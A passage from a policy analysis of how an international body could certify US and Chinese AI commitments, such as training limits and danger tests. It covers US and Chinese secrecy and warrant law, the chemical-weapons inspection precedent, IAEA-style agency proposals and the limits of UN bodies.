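Access to classified American information requires a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, and normally only US citizens can hold a clearance. A certifier without that access could not see the records of classified government work in a data centre that also does commercial work. At a 100,000-chip site, the certifier has to account for 92 per cent of capacity. If a military customer used a tenth of the chips for classified jobs, the workload records open to the certifier would cover at most 90 per cent. Washington would have to accept a substitute for the missing records, perhaps a sealed monitor that limited how fast the classified chips could exchange data with the rest.

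Secrecy laws also affect tests for dangerous capabilities. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it. A good test of whether a model could help someone build such a weapon may contain restricted information, and so may the model's answers. A foreign evaluator might therefore be able to see the score but not the questions.

### Warrants and the chemical weapons precedent

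The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that government safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a workplace whose owner had refused them. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it listed only four it had ever recognised: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. A treaty would not remove this protection. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution, and American law has followed that view since.

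Evidence from outside a site is easier to get. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. Federal agencies can often subpoena electricity bills and sales records from the companies that keep them. Looking for possible undeclared data centres is therefore legally simpler than entering them.

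Congress has already worked out how foreign inspectors can enter private American property within these limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors to chemical plants to check. Under the American implementing law of 1998, an inspection goes as follows:

1. The US National Authority, a government office, must authorise the visit, according to the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*. It also gives written notice to the site's owner and operator.
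2. The government asks for consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Warrants* section, the owner can refuse for any reason.
3. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. The text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, requires it to explain how the OPCW selected the site. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government's affidavit establishes the listed facts, such as that the convention is in force.
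4. For a challenge inspection, which another state requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant. govinfo gives the standard: probable cause, with a particular description of the place and of what the inspectors are looking for.

The routine procedure would suit the training-limit claim. A law could list the declared data centres. To inspect a site, the government would only have to show a judge that it was on the list and that the certifier had chosen it fairly, for example by lot.

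The challenge procedure is poorly suited to undeclared data centres. A criminal warrant requires reason to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime. The 1998 law made it a federal crime to possess chemical weapons, but no federal statute makes a large training run a crime. Congress would have to create an offence before a judge could issue the warrant. The US government would also have to show the judge its evidence, and if that evidence came from Chinese intelligence, Beijing might not want to hand it over.

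Under the U.S. Code's *National Security Exception*, the president may also refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the president decides that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention allows a state to limit what challenge inspectors see but not to turn them away, so Congress gave the president the power under domestic law to break a treaty commitment. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is no example from that period of how the United States would use this power against one.

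The same law bars inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. A similar rule for AI might keep test transcripts in the country, which would protect the developer but prevent the certifier's other experts from checking a disputed result.

Beijing would almost certainly ask for any veto that Washington kept. With a veto on each side, a certifier could inspect only what both leaders were willing to show at the time. Such inspections could still be worthwhile if the certifier had the right to announce a refusal, because an unexplained refusal at a particular data centre would be informative. An agreement that kept refusals secret would be much weaker.

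### China can inspect its companies, but outsiders need approval

China's own regulators already have some of the access a certifier would want. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, let them inspect a provider's training data and algorithms, and require the provider to explain both and give technical help. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that releasing a model's weights may not count as a public service. The measures also don't cover a model that a company builds and uses only internally, and the danger-test claim is about models at that stage.

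China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 goes further and asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao notes that it is guidance and gives independent evaluators no enforceable right of access. MacCarthy (2026) says in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China could easily adapt its existing pre-release review of AI-generated content to restrict models on safety grounds. That would give the state more power over its own companies, but an outsider would still need separate permission to see anything.

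Several laws restrict outside inspection. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities, with fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The ban applies more clearly to an American export-control investigator than to a neutral certifier, which is neither a court nor a police force. But the law also creates a category of "important data", whose loss could harm national security or the economy, and a company must pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. Chinese regulators count remote access from another country as sending data abroad, so the company would need the assessment even if the files stayed on a Chinese server and the inspector logged in from Geneva.

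China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as military and diplomatic matters. It allows Chinese bodies to share secrets with foreigners under state rules and a confidentiality agreement, but an inspector would have difficulty knowing in advance which files are secret. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, adds to this uncertainty because it also protects documents and data that aren't state secrets but relate to "national security and interests". A list of data centres with their power supplies and military customers could plausibly fit that description. Illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners can bring life imprisonment, or death in the gravest cases.

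China has its own version of the deemed export. Its Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese company or citizen provides controlled items, including technical data, to a foreign organisation or individual. Since 2020, a separate catalogue of restricted technology exports has included some AI technologies, such as personalised recommendation, the kind of software behind TikTok's video feed.

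All of these laws let the state grant access, except to technologies that the catalogue bans outright. Getting every responsible agency to agree may be harder. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, describe Chinese AI oversight as split among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies, with no specialised central agency for AI safety. A certifier might get data approval from one office and still need technology and secrecy approvals from others. American regulators spent years unable to fully inspect the audit papers of Chinese companies, which suggests how long this can take. China admits OPCW inspectors through a designated national office, and an AI agreement would need an office with at least as much authority over the other ministries.

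### Ways to give consent

| Route | What it can bind | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty approved by the US Senate | The United States as a state; private companies, in practice, once Congress passes an implementing law | The president withdraws; the implementing law stays until Congress repeals it |
| Executive agreement | Federal agencies, within the president's existing powers | A president withdraws |
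| Act of Congress | Companies in the United States, within constitutional limits | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Ratification in Beijing | The Chinese state and, with clear exemptions from other laws, its ministries and companies | China's leaders decide to leave and the legislature's standing committee approves |
| Company contract | Only the companies that sign | The contract expires, a party breaks it or a government forbids performance |

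A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. Even an approved treaty can be slow to take effect. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and President Bill Clinton signed the order putting it into operation in June 1999. Inspections of American chemical companies began in 2000. A limit on AI training can go out of date in less than three years, so a similar delay would be awkward. Treaties are also easier to leave than to join. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote.

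A president could act much faster with an executive agreement. He could open government facilities to the inspectors, instruct agencies to help them and have the Commerce Department grant export licences, but he could not force a private company to admit inspectors unless an existing statute gave him that power. A federal law from 1961 also forbids the executive to limit American "armaments" in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Opponents of a training limit would say that this law covers AI models the Pentagon uses.

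Congress could grant the missing power over companies by passing a law, either on its own or to approve an agreement the president had signed. A bill needs only simple majorities in both houses, though a Senate minority can usually block one with fewer than 60 supporters. MacCarthy proposes that American law allow cloud providers and model libraries to host foreign open models only after the models have passed safety certification. Chinese developers who wanted American users would then have a reason to submit to testing, and no inspector would need to enter China. The requirement wouldn't cover models that developers kept for internal use.

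The standing committee of China's National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and Chinese treaty law requires ratification when an agreement conflicts with existing statutes, as an inspection agreement probably would. The committee is very unlikely to reject a text that the party leadership supports, so China could consent faster than the United States. But China's consent would also depend more on the leadership's continued support, because no independent court would hold the government to the agreement. A statement signed by the two presidents would be quicker still but would leave all the statutes in place. The understanding on military AI that VOA could not find in writing has even less legal effect.

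Inspections under company contracts could start soonest. An owner who agrees to an inspection gives up the constitutional objection to it, so no warrant is necessary. But a company can't consent on the government's behalf. A contract between Anthropic and a Swiss auditor would not have survived the June order, and signing a contract would not authorise a Chinese company to disclose state secrets. For danger tests, the most practical early arrangement is a contract in each country backed by written government permission. Companies could still refuse to sign, which matters more for the training limit and undeclared data centres than for danger tests, because a company that refused could be doing the forbidden run.

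### Who protects the inspectors

International officials can usually claim immunity from lawsuits and prosecution for their official work. OPCW inspectors have stronger protection during a mission. The host state may not arrest them or search their papers, samples or approved equipment, though the head of the OPCW can waive their immunity from legal proceedings. Without such protection, a host could seize an inspector's laptop.

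The US president can grant immunities to an international organisation under a 1945 statute, but only if the United States takes part in the organisation through a treaty or an act of Congress. A certifier that the United States joined on the president's signature alone might not qualify. China grants these immunities mainly through the agreements it joins, so the agreement creating the certifier would need to include them.

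A private auditor has none of these protections by default. An American court can order the firm to produce its working papers, and a developer can sue it over an unfavourable report. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. An international organisation could hire private experts and extend its immunity to them for a mission. This would protect an auditing firm's technical staff better than a contract could.

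Immunity is weakest against an inspector's own government. Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol when China detained him during a visit home in 2018. A court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. Whatever the merits of that case, a certifier's Chinese staff would know about it when deciding whether to sign a finding against Beijing.

Immunity also makes it harder to punish an inspector who steals, because the host country can expel the thief but usually can't prosecute. The American chemical weapons law partly addresses this by letting companies claim compensation from the US government for harm inspectors cause. But a leaked set of weights might be worth more than any court would award, so developers would still have reason to limit what inspectors could copy.

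None of these protections covers the engineer who answers an inspector's questions. An American who wilfully breaks the export rules can face up to 20 years in prison, and a Chinese engineer could be prosecuted under the secrecy and espionage laws. Staff interviews will produce very little unless an agreement protects cooperating employees as well as inspectors.

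## A new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

Inspectors from an agency created by treaty can have rights of entry and immunities that private auditors lack. The IAEA has worked this way for nearly seventy years, and people have proposed copying it for AI since 2023. Neither the US nor China has publicly backed any of the proposals.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote with two colleagues that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency they proposed would cover every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers released their models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres adopted the comparison that summer, but nobody gave much detail.

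Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a fuller version. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether projects met them and help members share AI's benefits. It would develop in stages. Government institutes would first test models and pool their methods, summits would turn those methods into common standards, and the agency would then check compliance remotely. Inspectors would visit data centres only in the last stage.

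The IAEA also has a mandate to promote nuclear energy, which gives countries without nuclear programs a reason to join. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could attract members the same way. This would do little to attract the United States or China, which already have the models. The main incentive Belfield proposes is access to chips. Members would sell advanced chips only to countries that the agency had cleared, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. But China can already buy H200s under US licence without admitting inspectors, so an agency would have to offer something better.

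Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much stricter rules. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the training-limit example, and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could not quickly break the training ban. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Both countries would also continue to gather their own intelligence. This arrangement sounds more like a jointly owned inspectorate than a neutral third party. Scher and colleagues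 acknowledge that their plan could leak secrets, would give up the American lead and lacks the necessary political will.

OpenAI returned to the idea in May 2026, as Trump arrived in China to meet Xi. Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, said the company would support a US-led body that included China and could resemble the IAEA (Fox Business, *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.*). He suggested linking the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre with similar institutes abroad. By September the company wanted a US-led coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*) and American leadership on standards for AI that improves itself (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). American leadership may make the idea more acceptable in Washington, but the body would not be a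 neutral certifier, because one of the two inspected countries would be running it.

The version with the most government support came from Finland and Norway. On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Anews reports that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA.

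Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed by the launch, according to the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan, and the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Switzerland had not signed either. Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). By November, more than 30 countries had backed it.

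The appeal's signatories include close American allies and countries with strong ties to Beijing, which would help a future agency look neutral. But they have promised only to explore the idea of an agency, and the appeal doesn't define the thresholds.

The figure of 30 countries comes from Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, which argues that aviation is a better model than nuclear control because AI is already part of daily life, as nuclear technology never was. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries regulate their own airlines. Belfield describes the difference as one of degree, with an aviation-style body certifying jurisdictions and an IAEA-style body monitoring individual firms and facilities. Auditing regulators is less intrusive, but it works poorly when the government itself might be cheating. A certificate that Chinese regulators are competent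 won't reassure Washington if it suspects Beijing of secretly ordering a large training run.

### From treaty to finding

The IAEA's procedure has seven steps:

1. States adopt a statute. The IAEA's statute took effect in 1957. It created a secretariat, which employs the inspectors, and a Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit.
2. Each country signs a safeguards agreement that says what the agency may inspect. Countries that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards.
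3. The country declares its material and facilities, and reports changes.
4. Inspectors visit, count, take samples and install seals and cameras.
5. Analysts compare the declaration with the inspectors' results and with other information, such as satellite images and tips from other governments.
6. If the secretariat can't resolve a discrepancy, the director general reports it to the board, which votes on whether the country has broken its agreement.
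7. The board reports a violation to all members and to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. The agency itself has no power to punish anyone beyond withdrawing its own assistance and membership privileges.

According to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), the IAEA repeats the comparison of evidence for each country about once a year. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. A public database of model releases, patents and chip shipments could start immediately because it needs nobody's permission. A confidential inventory of the hardware in every data centre would be much more useful to a certifier, but Krawec rates it as hard to achieve for now because no body has the power to demand one.

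Nuclear inspectors use such inventories for bookkeeping. For each site they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

IAEA inspectors investigate if the difference between the nuclear material a site should have and the amount measured there is too large for measurement error to explain. The same method works for chips. A site that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships 5,000 elsewhere and scraps 1,000 should have 114,000 left. Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium, some of which sticks to the inside of pipes.

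The IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters. For plutonium, it uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a country making a bomb. An equivalent for AI would be the number of chips that could carry out a forbidden run within a year. An H200 at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP a year, so it would take about 8,000 chips to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

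Inspectors could detect that many missing chips fairly easily. If 8,000 of the 100,000 chips on a site's inventory had disappeared, an inspector who looked for 36 of the 100,000, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But the significant quantity would need frequent revision, unlike the plutonium figure, which has lasted for decades. Chips twice as fast would halve it, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would reduce it to about 80 chips.

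### What the United States and China accept from the IAEA

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and doesn't require any of them to accept safeguards. All five have accepted them anyway, under agreements known as voluntary offers. These agreements are the closest precedent for a neutral agency inspecting a strategic technology in both countries.

In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the agency's inspectors. West Germany, Japan and others were complaining that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors, and Johnson wanted to show that the United States wasn't asking them to accept anything it refused for its own civilian plants. The American agreement took effect in 1980 and covers all nuclear facilities except those with direct national security significance,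 and the US government alone decides which those are. China's agreement, which took effect in 1989, is narrower because it covers only the civilian facilities that the Chinese government chooses to list. Either government can take a facility off its list or withdraw nuclear material from safeguards.

The IAEA then selects very few sites from the lists. The American list has more than 200 facilities, but in recent years the agency has regularly inspected only one, a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Its published lists for China have shown three selected sites: a power reactor, a small research reactor and a uranium enrichment plant. The agency has a limited budget, and it learns little from confirming that a country with hundreds of nuclear weapons hasn't diverted material from a civilian reactor to make more.

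As a result, the agency reports only that the material it checked at the selected sites in these two countries stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn from safeguards as the agreement allows. It draws no conclusion about the rest of either country. For about 70 countries without nuclear weapons, it concludes each year that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It can conclude this only where the country has accepted full safeguards and an Additional Protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information.

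The United States also has an Additional Protocol, which lets it exclude whatever it considers sensitive for national security. Even with that exclusion, the agreement took more than ten years to come into force. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it in 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, and it took effect in 2009.

The voluntary offers show that both governments can accept foreign inspectors on their territory, but not that either would let them near its most sensitive work. An AI agency with the same terms could visit some commercial data centres and confirm that nothing forbidden was happening there, while each government excluded its military sites. Neither side would get the reassurance it wanted. The IAEA could accept such terms because its main job was always in countries without nuclear weapons.

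### Staff, pay and budget

The IAEA employs roughly 300 inspectors, compared with about 100 at the OPCW, and spends about €150 million a year of its regular budget on safeguards. It carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a Uppsala University blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. That is roughly €50,000 per activity.

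An AI agency could be smaller than the IAEA. Belfield thinks international governance could focus on the five to ten biggest companies, since nobody else can afford a frontier training run. Much of the work would be counting chips, checking seals and reading electricity meters, and the IAEA already trains engineers to do the nuclear equivalents.

Evaluating models requires much scarcer skills. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior machine-learning engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring a hundred such engineers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, more than half of what the IAEA spends on safeguards worldwide.

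Two governments that cared about the result could easily provide $100 million, a small fraction of the billions that a hundred thousand H200s cost. Hiring evaluators would be harder, because international organisations set pay by grade, and a new agency would need its members' permission to pay an evaluator several times as much as its director. It could borrow staff from AI companies instead, but those staff would be inspecting their employers or their employers' competitors.

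The agency would also have trouble keeping staff. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. Rotation has advantages for an AI agency, because the knowledge of someone who left frontier research seven years ago would be out of date, and short terms make it harder for one government to cultivate an inspector over decades. But every departing inspector would know things that developers would pay to learn. The agency could bar former staff from joining a developer for a few years, but then it would have to pay them even more.

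Software could do some of the inspection work. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, hopes that trustworthy "AI auditors" will help inspectors keep up as models improve, but he admits that nobody knows how well this would work. Using AI auditors would also create a new dispute about neutrality, because the most capable auditing model would probably come from an American or Chinese company. The agency might have to run one model from each country and refer their disagreements to a person.

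### Board votes and rejected inspectors

Brundage thinks an agency would need access to the chip supply chain and the largest data centres, and would also need to be credible as a neutral source of facts. He would base that credibility on rigorous procedures, professional norms and a highly international staff.

The IAEA's governance gives some idea of how Washington and Beijing might see such a body. Both sit on its board every year because the outgoing board designates the countries most advanced in nuclear technology as members. Each has one vote and no veto. In February 2006 both voted to report Iran to the Security Council. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with the United States in favour and China against. The inspectors had submitted a detailed technical report, but relations between the great powers were much worse than in 2006.

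A similar board for AI could outvote Beijing whenever the United States and its allies had a majority. If the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose needs both founders to agree, each could block a finding against itself. It would be better to let the chief inspector publish what the inspectors found without anyone's approval, and have the political body decide only whether it amounted to a violation. Governments could still vote against declaring a violation, but the inspectors' findings would already be public.

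A more practical problem is that countries can reject inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency gives the country the name, nationality and qualifications of each proposed inspector, and the country has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object later to someone it has already accepted. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors under these rules. The director general protested but could not send them back.

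Under the same rule, Washington could refuse every Chinese inspector and Beijing every American. Many of the people who have built or tested frontier models come from those two countries, so the agency would then have to recruit elsewhere. Beijing might also object to British or Canadian evaluators because their governments share intelligence with Washington. The remaining candidates could count chips, but there might not be enough of them to run danger tests. An agreement could limit refusals, perhaps by letting each government reject up to a fifth of the names on a list without giving reasons.

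### Keeping two rivals' secrets

The IAEA checks job applicants' backgrounds and references, has them sign confidentiality undertakings and restricts who can see each file. It has no intelligence service to investigate applicants, so an applicant's home government may know far more about that person than the agency does, including whether he or she works for that government's intelligence service. An AI agency would need stronger vetting, but it would have to avoid American or Chinese security clearances, because the government that grants clearances effectively chooses the staff.

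Iran has accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel, which the agency denies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a separate UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

Hackers are a threat too. In 2012 a group broke into an old IAEA server and published the email addresses of scientists who had worked with the agency, a minor loss compared with the theft of model weights.

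The IAEA's routine work is less sensitive than an AI certifier's would be, because inspectors normally weigh and sample material and have no reason to see a weapon design. But in the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the agency worked with the United States and Russia on a system for a harder task, inspecting plutonium from dismantled weapons. The shape and composition of the plutonium were secret, so engineers put the measuring instruments behind an "information barrier" that would display only a red or green light for each agreed property, such as whether the mass was above a set minimum. The jointly checked data centre would work on the same principle, but would display "match" or "no match" instead.

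The engineers built working prototypes and lawyers drafted a model agreement, but neither government put it into practice. An AI agency could borrow a lot from that work for the training limit, but much less for danger tests, which have no physical measurement to put behind a barrier.

### Objections and replies

Critics of an IAEA for AI often say that it would take too long. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities turn over every 6 to 24 months. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened in July 1957. At the same pace, an AI agency that negotiators began work on in December 2026 would open in July 2030. Its inspectors might then need years to gain real powers. The IAEA made its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway, and Belfield notes that its members agreed on the modern standard for inspections only in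 the early 1970s.

Belfield replies that the early steps are modest and some have already begun. Other inspectorates have moved faster. The OPCW started inspecting within months of the chemical weapons treaty taking effect in 1997, because governments had spent the previous four years hiring and training staff. The IAEA was ready to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran about six months after the signing, because it already employed the inspectors. An AI agency could save years by recruiting before a treaty is finished, but the treaty would still depend on the US Senate and the Chinese leadership.

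Another objection is that AI inspectors would have no fissile material to count. Belfield answers that training a model takes expensive machines and a great deal of electricity, even if the model itself is software. He adds that the goods on international nuclear export lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Brundage also thinks computing is easier to monitor than nuclear technology. The joint facility and monitoring hardware that Harack and colleagues describe would give inspectors something to measure.

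This reply works only until a model is finished, because no inventory can detect that someone has copied the model's weights. It also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that the best models will keep needing more computing power. If better methods let a developer train a dangerous model on a few hundred chips, an inspector would learn very little from counting chips.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise a related difficulty. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so finding them doesn't prove a violation the way finding sarin would, since that nerve agent has no civilian use. Uranium is closer to chips, because it can fuel a power station or a bomb. The IAEA handles this by setting physical limits, such as how far a country can enrich its uranium. A limit on the size of training runs would do a similar job, though size is a much rougher guide to danger than enrichment.

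The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention raises doubts about whether anyone would use an agency's strongest powers. When a member demands a challenge inspection, the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 12 hours to block it by a three-quarters majority. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and can then delay entry to the site until 108 hours after the team reaches the country. In those four and a half days, a developer could not remove 100,000 chips from a data centre, but it could delete a training run's records in an afternoon.

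Members did not use this power for at least 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it goes unused when the suspect has a great-power patron. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes a case in which the suspect was itself a great power. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but no official OPCW investigation followed. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence. The United States and China would each have these reasons to hesitate, along with the fear that the other would demand an inspection in return.

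Andersson Sundén and colleagues would take the decision to inspect away from governments. Unusual electricity use or chip sales would trigger an inspection automatically, so nobody would have to make an accusation. This is a good idea, but false alarms could make it unworkable. If each of 50 sites had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month, the agency would make six unnecessary inspections a year. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree whether to allow three inspections a year or seven.

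Brundage's own doubts are about what happens after a finding. He writes that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran's nuclear program, and Iran was bombed anyway. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's vote, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. A certifier's job is to establish facts, so it can't be blamed for failing to prevent a war. But a government that wanted certification to protect its data centres from attack would surely notice that some of the bombed sites were ones Iran had declared and inspectors had visited.

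Belfield himself thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it. He cites the general antagonism between the US and China, Chinese objections to the chip export controls, and American and allied fears of Chinese espionage. The agency he expects would consist of US allies. It could develop inspection methods and a track record, and China could join later, as it joined the IAEA in 1984. But the Soviet Union was a member from the beginning, so neither Cold War rival had to join an agency that the other had designed. China would have little reason to trust an agency that US allies had built around export controls aimed at China.

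His prediction, made in September 2024, still looks right. OpenAI has since argued for including China, but *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that the two governments' AI dialogue has no verification or enforcement.

### Which claims the agency could certify

The training limit suits this kind of agency best, because checking it mostly involves declarations, inventories and records. The certificate's reliability would depend on the terms of access. Suppose a country declared 50 data centres and the agency could visit five of them a year, chosen at random. If a forbidden run took place at one site, the inspectors would have only a 10 per cent chance of visiting that site that year. The agency would therefore need monitoring equipment at all 50 and would use visits mainly to check that nobody had tampered with it. If the country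 could also withhold military sites, as under the voluntary offers, the agency would have to state that in the certificate.

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could miss undeclared data centres, as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons program. Inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had pursued the program for years, partly at the same complex where they had been making routine visits. The agency had been checking what Iraq declared and had little authority to look further, so governments created the Additional Protocol to broaden its powers. With similar powers, plus satellite images and chip sales records, an AI agency could report that it had found no sign of a large undeclared data centre, but it could not honestly certify that none existed. Judging by the voluntary offers, neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to grant it those powers soon.

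The danger-test claim would be the hardest for a new agency to certify with its own staff. The agency could begin by watching other evaluators run agreed tests and confirming that they had followed the procedure, but its certificate might not stay true for long. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem: inspectors can keep track of the ten largest data centres, but they may not be able to tell whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react to cheating. Brundage thinks that for some changes to an AI system, the time to react could be hours or even seconds. An agency that visited once a month would find out too late, so the danger-test certificate would need continuous monitoring of the model in use, or an expiry date measured in days.

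## United Nations bodies and the Shanghai-based organisation

The United Nations already exists, and both the United States and China belong to it, so it would not take years to set up. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory group, notes that many parts of the UN deal with AI. Each has its own specific mandate, and five could plausibly play some part in certification.

| Body | What it may do | Its limit |
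|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Order countries to admit inspectors; impose sanctions | Either country can veto the order |
| General Assembly | Recommend, create new bodies and set the UN's budget | It can't oblige a country to open a site |
| Secretary-General | Alert the Council, mediate and send fact-finding teams | The teams need the host's consent |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess existing research and publish reports | It has no right to enter sites or demand data |
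| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Set technical standards; coordinate radio frequencies and satellite orbits | It has no inspectors, and most of its standards are voluntary |

### Why the Security Council can compel neither country

Only the Security Council can order a country to admit inspectors. It did this to Iraq in 1991 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace. A decision needs nine votes from the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The United States and China can therefore each block an order to open their own data centres. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on compulsory measures. Changing the veto rule would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent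 members.

An accusation against a permanent member may fail for lack of votes before a veto matters. In November 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its claim that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

The veto can also end an existing inspection body. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although 13 members voted to keep it. If the Council created an AI certifier with a one-year mandate, Russia could close it the same way, even if Washington and Beijing both wanted it to continue. A certifier with an open-ended mandate would instead be hard to close, because any permanent member could veto a resolution to end it.

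The Council could still help if the two governments had already reached an agreement. In 2015 it endorsed the Iran nuclear deal and asked the IAEA to verify it. The same resolution included a clause that, once triggered, would restore UN sanctions on Iran unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but China and Russia refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could include a similar clause. But each government would have to vote in advance for penalties against itself, and a permanent member that ignores sanctions on Iran would probably ignore sanctions on its own companies.

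### What the Council heard in September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the French foreign minister chaired a Council meeting on AI at which heads of AI companies spoke. Anthropic's Dario Amodei came closest to asking for certification. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he wanted countries to test models to common standards, strengthen their systems for evaluation and verification, and tell one another about serious safety incidents. He also asked for agreements banning the use of AI to make biological weapons.

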